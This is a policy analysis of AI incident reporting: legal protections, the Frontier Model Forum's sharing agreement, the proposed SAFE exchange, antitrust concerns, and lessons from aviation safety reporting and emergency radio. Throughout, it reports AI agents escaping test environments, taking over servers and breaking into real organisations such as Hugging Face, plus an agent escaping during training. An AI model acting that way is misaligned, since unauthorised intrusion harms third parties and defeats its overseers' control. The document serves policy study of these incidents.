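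Developers will also hesitate to report early if an honest mistake can be used against them. Moran's bill would keep reports out of lawsuits and stop governments from using them to regulate or punish the developer, although investigators could still use evidence they obtained elsewhere. That protection is generous, perhaps too generous for a final report written after months of investigation, but it is easier to justify for an early notice written in a hurry.

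The notice should also separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects. OpenAI could have reported on 5 July that it had confirmed the administrator access, suspected its own agents and did not know whether they had reached the internet. Recipients could then have started checking their own systems without mistaking the suspicion for a confirmed fact.

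## Confidential incident sharing between AI companies

A company that has had an incident can also warn other companies privately, whether or not a law requires a report. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to do this. A much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, drafted a second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in August 2026. The Forum's channel is in use, but it reaches only six companies and outsiders know little about it. SAFE suits incidents like the July breach much better, but in early September it was still a draft, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance.

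### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum has had a mandate to set up information sharing since its launch in July 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for a year to define what they would share. All six members signed the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The membership was the same in June 2026, when the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed it for a congressional subcommittee. Sharing is voluntary, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides it into three categories.

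| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

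The third category fits the July events best, because the models were the attackers and the first two categories mostly concern attacks on AI models. When OpenAI warned JFrog about a software flaw on 6 July, it could also have used this category to tell the other five members that agents in a hacking test had taken over a server. Anthropic started checking its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, so either no such warning went out or Anthropic did not act on it. Hugging Face would not have received a warning, because it is not a member.

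The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders do not know what a member may do with the information it receives. This matters in an emergency. If OpenAI sends Anthropic the name of a compromised server, Anthropic may need to pass that name to its cloud host within minutes. Security teams often handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders put on messages. "Red" means only the individual recipients may see the message, "amber" allows limited sharing inside the recipient's organisation and with its clients, "green" allows sharing within the security community, and "clear" allows publication. Any shared alert format could easily include a field with these four values.

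In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Outsiders have little way to check this. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business commentary that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April that they were using the Forum to share methods of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models. The copying works by distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

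So close competitors can cooperate when an outsider threatens them all. It is harder for a company to tell its competitors that its own model has attacked someone. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that responsible sharing needs clearer frameworks and protections.

### What SAFE would require

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, announced the SAFE draft on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote the draft and modeled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. One of these organizations was the main victim of the July breach.

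Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what members would have to report:

- an AI system gets into another organisation's system, or exploits it, without authorisation;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a production target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised;
- certain near misses.

Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. At least one member, Uber, can already do much of this. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the chain of causes behind an agent's actions. Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day and has given it to the alliance. Members would do better to keep only a fingerprint of each credential,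 because a collection of stolen keys would attract thieves.

The draft sets five deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report between them.

| Deadline | What a member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, if security and legal constraints allow |
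| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The first deadline is the biggest difference from the reporting laws, under which reports go to the authorities and not to the victim.

The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a member must report even if it believed that the target was simulated. This rule may well be a response to an account that Anthropic published a few days before the draft came out. The account describes how Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations after receiving instructions stating that everything they could see was a simulation.

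The rule is good, mainly because it saves time. Nobody can quickly establish what an agent was trying to do, and METR's reviewers needed days inside OpenAI just to study how the agents had behaved. A company can usually find out much sooner whether its agent logged in to somebody else's server.

The duty to report continued probing is weaker because it starts only when the operator suspects something. An operator that does not monitor its agents suspects nothing, so it has nothing to report unless the agents gain access. The rule would be stronger if it applied whenever a reasonable operator would have been suspicious.

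### The July breach under SAFE's rules

Suppose SAFE had been running in the summer of 2026 with OpenAI and Hugging Face as members, and that the four business days start when a company learns of an event. OpenAI's deadlines would have looked like this:

| What OpenAI knew | Reportable? | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents that should be isolated are leaving each other messages | Possibly, as a near miss | 2 July |
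| 5 July: someone or something has taken over a test server | Probably, as a near miss | 9 July |
| 20 July: its agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes | 24 July |
| 28 July: its agents also got into accounts on four other services | Yes | 3 August at the latest |

Only the near-miss reports would have been due before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. But the on-call staff who saw the June alert advised that the test could continue, and people who think an event is harmless are unlikely to report it. The 9 July report is more plausible, since OpenAI had opened a security incident by then. It would have reached SAFE on a Thursday, two days before the break-in. SAFE's analysts would have had to read it, realise that the agents might get out and warn companies such as Hugging Face by Friday night. Four business days is a reasonable time for a report that people will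 study later, but an urgent warning needs a separate, faster message.

SAFE would not have helped the two companies find each other either. The duty to notify affected organisations depends on the sender knowing whose agent did what. Neither company knew this until they connected the cases themselves on 20 July, four days before OpenAI's report was due. SAFE could fix this by letting a victim send its indicators to every member at once and ask whether anyone recognises them.

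The rules would have made little difference immediately after 20 July, because OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. OpenAI published its full technical report a week after the 30-day deadline, although its earlier public statements might have counted as the preliminary report.

SAFE would have been most useful for the fault at Irregular, the testing company whose misconfigured environments led to break-ins by both Anthropic's and Meta's models. Anthropic had identified its cases by Friday 24 July, so its report would have been due on 30 July. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE's reviews would cover a member's suppliers as well as its models, so an analyst would have asked who set up the test and could have warned Irregular's other clients without naming Anthropic. Irregular knew about the fault from 27 July and could have warned its clients sooner. But a supplier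 in that position has strong reasons to keep quiet, so it helps if a second organisation can also send the warning.

### Who has joined

The alliance launched on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. Members include BlackRock, Capital One, Intel, Visa and the French AI developer Mistral. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, so they could in principle pass warnings between the two, if the Forum's agreement allows it.

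The Stack reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined the alliance when it moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. SiliconANGLE had listed Google as absent in August. Two of these three companies have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations, so SAFE would lack the developers whose reports it needs most.

Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance to improve security tools for open-source software, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi-K3, an open-weight model almost as capable as the best closed ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic stayed out because of concerns that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety tests of all models. That reason has little to do with incident reports. *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the alliance's website, argues that open models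 are fundamental to secure AI. A company could reasonably reject that view and still want to exchange incident reports. SAFE would probably attract more developers if they could take part without joining the alliance.

SAFE would still be of some use without them. Its draft also invites deployers, cloud and tool companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, the organisations an agent is likely to attack. If Hugging Face had taken part without OpenAI, SAFE would have received the victim's half of the July evidence.

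Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback", but the companies most likely to object had not joined. On 2 September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and there has been little public sign since then that the exchange has started work.

### Who would run the exchange

The draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings, and it would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". The move to the Linux Foundation reduces Nvidia's influence. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), the foundation sees its role as giving competitors a neutral place to work on shared infrastructure. But the foundation's money comes largely from technology companies, many of which sell AI products.

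Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and licensed pilot, thinks SAFE is too close to the industry. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Accascina points out that pilots trust NASA with their mistakes because it is a public body that neither regulates nor competes with them, and that SAFE has no equivalent. The article proposes that bodies such as the OECD help write the definitions and report formats, but it does not ask for government control. These bodies should be involved from the start, it argues, because the definitions and formats would be much harder to change after a trial phase. The OECD already has a reporting framework, so its involvement would also reduce the number of competing forms.

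Accascina also proposes keeping reports confidential while publishing the lessons from them, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company that had the incident could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but could not decide alone what SAFE publishes. This is better than the draft's looser plan to publish "where appropriate", which a nervous company could interpret as permission never to publish.

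In a comment below the article, Justin Flores raises a harder problem. Air traffic controllers can see a plane enter the wrong airspace whether or not its pilot reports it, but outsiders often learn about an AI incident only when the developer chooses to disclose it. Flores mentions an agent called ROME that escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. By Flores's account, the company's firewall caught it, staff at first took it for an ordinary security incident, and the story then appeared as an anecdote in a long technical paper that the press overlooked for months. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. It would, but a voluntary record will contain fewer of the incidents that companies most want to hide.

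### Why companies stay silent

The most obvious reason is fear of lawsuits. SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that reports. TinyFish, in an unsigned commentary, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It concludes that lawyers for an injured party could demand the records a company had preserved for SAFE.

This fear is less justified for serious incidents, because a company in the United States that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence anyway. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have deleted its logs after 20 July. The fear is more justified for near misses. If nobody was hurt, a company could normally let the records expire, but under SAFE it would keep them and add a written account of its own mistakes. Legal protection would help most with near misses, since other companies could learn the most from them with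 the least harm. Moran's bill in Congress would protect reports to the government, but it is unclear whether it would protect reports to a private exchange.

An article from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, says companies already work around the problem by collecting user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "incident" or "harm". The article warns that product liability law may make it even harder for companies to collect incidents. It also advises company lawyers that incident reports are the best way to show that products are getting safer, but that advice may not reassure a lawyer who is defending a particular case.

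Companies also worry about their reputations. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs and found six in which its models had attacked real organisations. A competitor that never looked would have had nothing to report and might have appeared safer. SAFE could correct for this by publishing how many runs each member reviewed and how many incidents that member found.

Competitors could also benefit from a detailed report. The main model in the July breach was unreleased, and a full trace would have shown other developers what it could do. The trace of a capable agent is also good training material for a rival model, so companies working together to prevent distillation will not want to share their agents' reasoning with an exchange of 120 members. A first report could instead contain only the indicators, the time, the kind of failure and the supplier involved, while the company or an independent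 investigator keeps the full trace.

The company that reports bears all these costs, while most of the benefits go to others. Mengesha makes this argument about AI safety in general, saying that companies invest too little in coordination because its costs are concentrated on a few organisations while its benefits are spread across many. Mengesha calls the result a coordination gap.

Suppose 20 companies run similar agents and one has a near miss. Reporting it costs that company $200,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and each of the other 19 saves $50,000 by fixing the same fault early. The others save $950,000 in total, so the group is $750,000 better off, but the company that reported has lost $200,000. If every company has one near miss a year and reports it, each spends $200,000 and saves $950,000. But any one company could keep an extra $200,000 by reading the others' reports and sending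 none.

A common remedy is to give information only to members that contribute. This is hard to apply to incidents, because a company with nothing to report may be careful or lucky, or may not be looking for incidents. The remedy also conflicts with Accascina's proposal to make the lessons public, because publishing them would do the most good but remove a reason to join. SAFE could give its members early, detailed warnings and publish a general version later.

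Mengesha's argument also helps explain who joined the alliance. Many members are deployers, security firms and cloud companies, which would receive more useful warnings than they would have to send. OpenAI and Anthropic, at least last summer, would have had to send more than they received.

### Antitrust law

AI developers compete with each other, so their lawyers also worry about antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them, but usually judge an exchange of information by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition.

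Companies have generally been able to share security information without breaking antitrust law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce that law, said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to violate it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing such information, but the act is temporary, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. The exemption would probably cover the name of a server that an agent had attacked from. It is less likely to cover test results on what an unreleased model can do, which belong to the Forum's third category.

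In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

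The case for a waiver is that even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. A cautious lawyer may therefore tell engineers not to call a competitor. Three of the four companies that the subscribers sued belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Plaintiffs could point to its meetings as an opportunity to make a secret deal, even if the members discussed only jailbreaks.

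The case against a waiver is that ordinary incident sharing already seems to be legal, and that large companies could abuse an exemption. For example, six developers allowed to agree on "safety" might set rules that smaller competitors could not afford to meet. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

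Guidance would be quicker to write than a law and easier to correct. Companies would know what the regulators will tolerate, but the guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could still have sued. Guidance is probably enough for incident sharing, because a customer would struggle to show that a warning about a stolen key had raised prices or reduced choice.

### Sharing warnings and pausing together

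The subscribers' lawsuit is about an alleged agreement to slow down, which is legally very different from an exchange of warnings. A warning leaves each company free to decide what to do. If competitors agree to stop selling or training models, their customers get less, and a court could see this as an agreement to limit output even if the companies had good intentions.

Several things that an emergency interface might do fall between these two extremes.

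| What companies do | Effect on customers | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send each other indicators of an attack | None | Low |
| Warn each other about a faulty test environment | None | Low, if the warning leaves out prices and release plans |
| Pause one agent when its victim asks | One customer loses one agent for a short time | Low, since each provider decides alone |
| Agree in advance on when to pause single sessions | The same, but under a common rule | Fairly low, if the rule is narrow and public |
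| Agree to withdraw or delay whole models together | Customers lose products from several companies at once | High without government authority |

The freight company needed only the third of these when a retailer's agent was cancelling its bookings. The company's engineer is a victim and does not compete with the provider, and stopping one session has no noticeable effect on the market for AI models.

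A plan for a joint halt of several companies' models would need a law or a government order behind it, because AI providers have no regulator like the SEC to approve a common rule. Until such a law or order exists, providers can reduce the risk by sending warnings without recommending a common response, and by each recording why it decided to pause.

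## Aviation's incident reports and flight recorders

SAFE is modeled on aviation, where pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA's system began after an airliner crashed because its crew misread an instruction that another airline's crew had misread six weeks earlier. A similar system would suit near misses in AI, provided employees could report without their company's permission. Flight recorders are harder to copy, mainly because no accident investigator can take an AI company's logs the way a public investigator can take an airline's recorder after an accident.

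### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was heading for Washington National Airport when strong winds forced it to divert to Dulles. The controller there cleared the crew for the approach to runway 12 while they were still 44 miles out. The captain thought this allowed him to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The plane hit a mountain 25 miles short of the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

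The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the controller expected the crew to follow the minimum altitudes on their chart, while the captain expected the controller to clear him only once he was past all obstacles. The official procedures relied on terms such as "radar arrival" that nobody had defined, so the NTSB called for a single glossary for pilots and controllers. AI companies also need a shared glossary for words like "suspend" and "shut down".

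Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach that October. They landed safely, then looked at the chart again and realised how low they had been. They told their employer, which had started an anonymous reporting programme in January. The accident report does not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies it as United.

United took the report seriously and contacted the control tower at Dulles. It understood that controllers would in future wait until flights were closer to the airport before clearing them, and would watch them on radar when they had time. Several of United's other pilots read the chart correctly, so it saw no need to recommend changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. In a notice that went to its own crews but not to TWA's, United reminded pilots that "cleared for approach" generally left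 them on their own.

Sharing that notice might have saved Flight 514, but the US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the phrase. The FAA cautioned its controllers about a similar misunderstanding in December 1970, then cancelled the caution six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness as a contributing factor. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot who received a similar clearance asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed without trouble. A warning therefore needs to reach the people in danger as well as the authority that can change the rules.

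### How NASA handles a report

Witnesses told the NTSB that people had not reported unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975, but it could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* says the FAA recognised that this role would discourage trust in the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which has aviation researchers and no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

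Anyone may report, including controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's briefing describe what happens next:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A separate strip holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the names still on it.
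3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a detail.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip to the reporter as a dated receipt and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts combine reports of the same event and add the most useful ones to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

When an analyst spots a hazard, NASA removes the identities from the report and alerts whoever can fix the problem, without waiting for the last step. It sends an Alert Bulletin if the hazard is urgent and a "For Your Information" notice if it is less so. In 2023, for example, NASA warned the FAA that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while waiting to land. The FAA promised to correct the charts by October.

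NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but it can reach pilots directly through a monthly newsletter of anonymous stories, which gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

### Protection from penalties

The FAA may not use an incident report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the reported mistake in some other way, it still waives the penalty as long as the reporter meets certain conditions.

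Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude on 1 March, notices at once, and sends NASA a report on 9 March. Two weeks later the FAA finds the error in its radar data. It may formally record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, because the pilot reported the error within ten days. The pilot proves this with the strip NASA returned.

The waiver does not apply if the pilot broke the rule deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident, if it showed that the pilot was not competent to fly, or if the FAA had found the pilot in violation on another occasion in the previous five years. These limits are sensible, and the ten-day deadline brings in reports while people still remember what happened. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

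### What the number of reports does not show

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's newsletter *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the usual intake as more than 10,000 reports a month. It counts fewer for February 2026, when the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

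These figures cannot measure how often things go wrong, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. If pilots make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 20% of them, NASA receives 200 reports. If they make 800 the next year and report 30%, it receives 240, a fifth more, even though pilots made fewer errors.

The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. NASA received 107,879 in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Last year, monthly submissions to a smaller programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June (AIN, 2025). ACSF, the foundation that runs it, suggested winter weather, holiday traffic and better training as explanations, but cautioned that employees might have been reporting less. ACSF (2026) has since concluded that such data can be used to identify where risk is concentrated, but not yet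 to measure how much it has changed.

The reports may be wrong as well as incomplete. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify or validate them. The waiver probably skews the sample too, since a pilot who has broken a rule gains more from reporting than one who has only noticed a confusing sign. One honest report can still reveal a bad chart, but these problems would make report counts an unreliable way to rank airlines or AI companies.

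### From five measurements to 88

An aircraft's "black boxes" are a flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as altitude and speed, and a cockpit voice recorder, which picks up conversations, radio calls and other sounds. *Aviation Recorder Overview*, by the NTSB's Grossi (2006), traces how regulators decided what the data recorder must contain.

Regulators' first two attempts to require flight recorders failed because no suitable device existed. They issued a rule in the early 1940s, postponed its deadline three times and withdrew it in 1944. They tried again in 1947 and gave up the next year. The third rule, in 1957, succeeded because suitable recorders were available by then.

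| Rule | Aircraft | What the recorder must log |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Larger airliners that fly above 25,000 feet | Altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time |
| 1972 | Models that the FAA certified after September 1969 | The same, plus engine thrust, pitch, roll and the position of flaps and controls |
| 1987–88 | Airliners built after October 1991 | 28 measurements |
| 1997 | Airliners built after August 2002 | 88 measurements |

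The 1972 rule had a large loophole. Its requirements depended on when the FAA first certified a model, so a manufacturer could build a new Boeing 737 years later and still fit a recorder that captured only five measurements. An AI logging rule that exempted every product based on an older model would have the same loophole.

For 30 years investigators asked for better flight recorders, and the FAA repeatedly refused because of the cost. After two fatal 737 crashes, the NTSB urged the FAA to require better ones on every 737 by the end of 1995. The FAA did not agree, and its 1997 rule gave airlines until August 2001 to comply.

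### How the data survive a crash

Early recorders sat in the cockpit or the wheel well, where crashes often destroyed them. In the 1960s the FAA had airlines move them towards the tail and raised the impact test from 100 times the force of gravity to 1,000. The test is now 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds. A recorder must also withstand 1,100°C flames for 30 minutes, a month in seawater, and the pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet.

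Some of these tests exist because earlier recorders failed. Magnetic-tape recorders passed a short test in a very hot fire, but longer fires after real crashes ruined the tape. So current recorders must also survive ten hours in an oven at 260°C.

A flight recorder stops when it loses power, however strong its casing. Both recorders on Swissair Flight 111 stopped almost six minutes before the plane crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing 229 people. American and Canadian investigators recommended a backup power supply that would keep the voice recorder running for ten minutes. The FAA agreed within weeks and promised to propose a rule by the end of summer 1999, but it didn't publish the proposal until February 2005. An AI log on the same server as the agent has a similar weakness, because whatever disables the server also stops the log.

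### Who may listen

After an accident, NTSB staff take both recorders to their laboratory. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a committee then listens to the voice recording and writes a transcript. The committee usually includes the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Each member can explain sounds that the others might miss and object if the transcript is unfair.

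Congress forbids the NTSB to release any cockpit audio. The NTSB publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript, at a public hearing or when it releases most of the factual reports. The FAA may not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

Once the investigation ends, the recorder returns to its owner, and the FAA has no control over what an airline does with it. When the FAA proposed longer recordings, pilots' unions objected that employers or prosecutors might misuse them. Some commenters also feared that pilots would talk less freely in the cockpit, which could cause accidents. The FAA decided that the benefit to investigators outweighed these concerns. But it has declined to require the cockpit video that the NTSB recommends in *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, citing privacy, security and cost.

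### The long wait for a 25-hour recording

When cockpit voice recorders became compulsory in 1966, they kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, and later the last two hours. They make room for new sound by recording over the oldest. A crash usually cuts the power and stops the recorder, but after a near miss the plane keeps flying and the recorder may erase the evidence.

In July 2017, an Air Canada jet almost landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where other planes were waiting. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) and *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* give the dates of what followed.

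| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The NTSB recommends 25-hour recorders for new aircraft |
| January 2021 | Europe requires them on large new aircraft |
| December 2023 | The FAA proposes a similar rule |
| May 2024 | Congress requires them on both new and existing airliners |
| May 2025 | The deadline for new airliners |
| February 2026 | The FAA publishes its final rule |
| February 2029 | The deadline for smaller new aircraft |
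| May 2030 | The deadline for existing airliners |

Between the NTSB's recommendation and January 2024, overwritten recordings hampered at least 14 more investigations. That month a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet over Oregon, and the airline failed to preserve the voice recording.

A crew can save a recording by pulling the recorder's circuit breaker after landing. The NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to include this kind of step in their procedures. The FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (July 2026) recommended it but did not require it. AI companies that delete logs after 30 days face the same problem. A longer retention period helps, but somebody still has to know when and how to stop the deletion.

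Cost explains part of the delay. On a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Replacing a recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000, or $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft in the FAA's estimate. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would lower the total to about $338 million. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, but Congress set a deadline for them.

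### Could AI companies copy this?

ASRS and SAFE differ most in who reports. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, whereas SAFE's draft has companies report on themselves. United acted in good faith in 1974 and still decided that its near miss needed no wider warning. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed agents' forbidden internet access. If someone on that team could have written to an outside body, its analysts would have had the report weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The analysts might not have understood the report's importance, but they could at least have asked whether other laboratories had seen anything similar.

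Companies could still take part. NASA also accepts copies of reports from organisations' internal systems, and an AI exchange could do the same.

Removing identities from reports would be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but only a few companies run hundreds of agents at once on unreleased models, so any competitor could guess who had reported a server takeover during a test of 898 hacking tasks. The exchange would have to publish less detail, perhaps only that agents had found a way out of a certain kind of test environment.

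Immunity is even harder to copy from aviation. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them, and no single regulator has that role in AI. AI companies also worry at least as much about private lawsuits as about regulatory penalties, and the FAA's waiver does not cover lawsuits. The waiver does not bind employers either, so under a similar one, an AI engineer who reported a near miss could still lose their job unless a law or contract prevented it.

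NASA offers some protection against lawsuits by keeping very little, since a court cannot obtain a report that NASA has destroyed. SAFE's draft instead instructs members to preserve their prompts, traces and credentials. The two approaches could work together if the company kept the evidence and the exchange kept only an anonymous summary. Aviation's exception for accidents would also be worth keeping. It would probably have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face from protection, but an engineer who reported the alert of 27 June or the server takeover of 5 July could have been protected.

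AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR and Redwood could study the July agents only because OpenAI gave them access, and they did not review the company's response. An NTSB investigator would also want to read the messages the on-call staff exchanged when they decided that the test could continue, which are the closest equivalent to a cockpit voice recording. An outsider can see those messages only if OpenAI agrees or a court orders it. A law could give an independent investigator access to both the logs and the messages, but the staff would need the same protection as pilots. Otherwise, they would discuss the next alert by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

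Upgrading existing systems should be easier for AI companies, because they can add a field to a log with a software update instead of refitting 23,000 aircraft. But refitting was only part of aviation's delay, since the FAA took more than five years after the NTSB's recommendation just to propose the 25-hour rule.

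## Emergency radio in the United States before and after 9/11

Nobody can order all the police forces, fire departments and ambulance services in the United States to buy radios that work together. The FAA has that kind of power over American airlines and can make them all fit the same flight recorder, even if it takes years. Emergency services have had the core of a common radio standard since 1993, and the federal government has given them billions of dollars for equipment. Yet when inspectors tested 479 radio users at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2012, only one could talk on the department's common channel, although every radio the inspectors analysed was capable of it. Incompatible equipment had been an obstacle for decades, but by then weak authority and lack of practice were bigger ones.

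### Why police and fire radios could not reach each other

Two radios can connect only if they use the same frequency and turn speech into a signal in the same way. American emergency services use frequencies scattered between 25 and 4,990 megahertz, according to *First Responders* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). VHF signals travel farther, which suits the countryside, while UHF signals get through walls better, which suits cities. Most radios covered only one band, so a county sheriff and a city fire chief could each buy the right radio for the job and be unable to speak to each other.

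Even radios that shared a band could not always communicate. Many larger departments use trunked systems, in which a computer assigns each conversation to a free channel. Manufacturers designed their own control signals for these systems, so a competitor's radio could not join the network even on the right frequency.

Two identical radios can also fail to connect if they aren't programmed with the same channels or they encrypt speech with different keys. The FBI encrypts its radio traffic to protect its agents, but in 2007 federal agencies had no procedure for sharing keys with local police. FBI officials told GAO that they needed written permission to share their frequencies, although the government had dropped that rule the year before.

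Police and fire departments also have separate dispatchers and commanders, so an officer who can hear the other department's channel may still not know whose instructions to follow. GAO warns that letting everybody talk to everybody could make a system collapse under the traffic. When agencies could not connect, they lent each other radios or paired up their staff so that each person could relay messages to their own agency.

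### The Air Florida crash and the 1996 warning

On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida jet took off from Washington in a snowstorm, hit a bridge and sank in the Potomac River. The crash killed 78 people. Half an hour later a subway train derailed in the same city, killing three more. Rescuers came from the city, Virginia and federal agencies, and many could not talk to each other by radio.

In 1989 public safety associations, government agencies and manufacturers started Project 25 to write standards for compatible radios. Frequencies were a separate problem. The FCC managed them for state and local agencies, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) managed them for federal ones. In the mid-1990s the FCC and NTIA set up a joint advisory committee on emergency radio. The committee warned in its report that emergency services had too few frequencies and no dependable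 way to communicate across agencies. It asked for more spectrum within five years, some of it for all agencies to share.

The committee's report was dated 11 September 1996. Congress responded the next year by setting aside 24 megahertz of spectrum, but television stations were already using those frequencies. Some stations stayed until the country finished switching to digital broadcasting in 2009.

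### What failed at the World Trade Center

New York's firefighters knew that their radios worked badly in the Twin Towers. After the 1993 bombing, signals often failed to get through the steel and concrete floors, and so many fire companies used one channel that nobody could understand them. The next year the Port Authority, which owned the towers, installed a repeater, a device that amplifies and retransmits weak signals. McKinsey consultants later found that the fire department's handheld radios were unreliable without a repeater, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *New York City's Public Safety Communications Three Years After*.

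The Port Authority recommended leaving the repeater on at all times, but the fire department wanted it on only when needed because it could interfere with other operations nearby. As a result, it had to be turned on during the attack. According to *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, somebody pressed one button on the repeater's console in the North Tower at 8:54 that morning, which let firefighters' handheld radios use the repeater. Nobody pressed the second button, which was needed for the console's handset to work.

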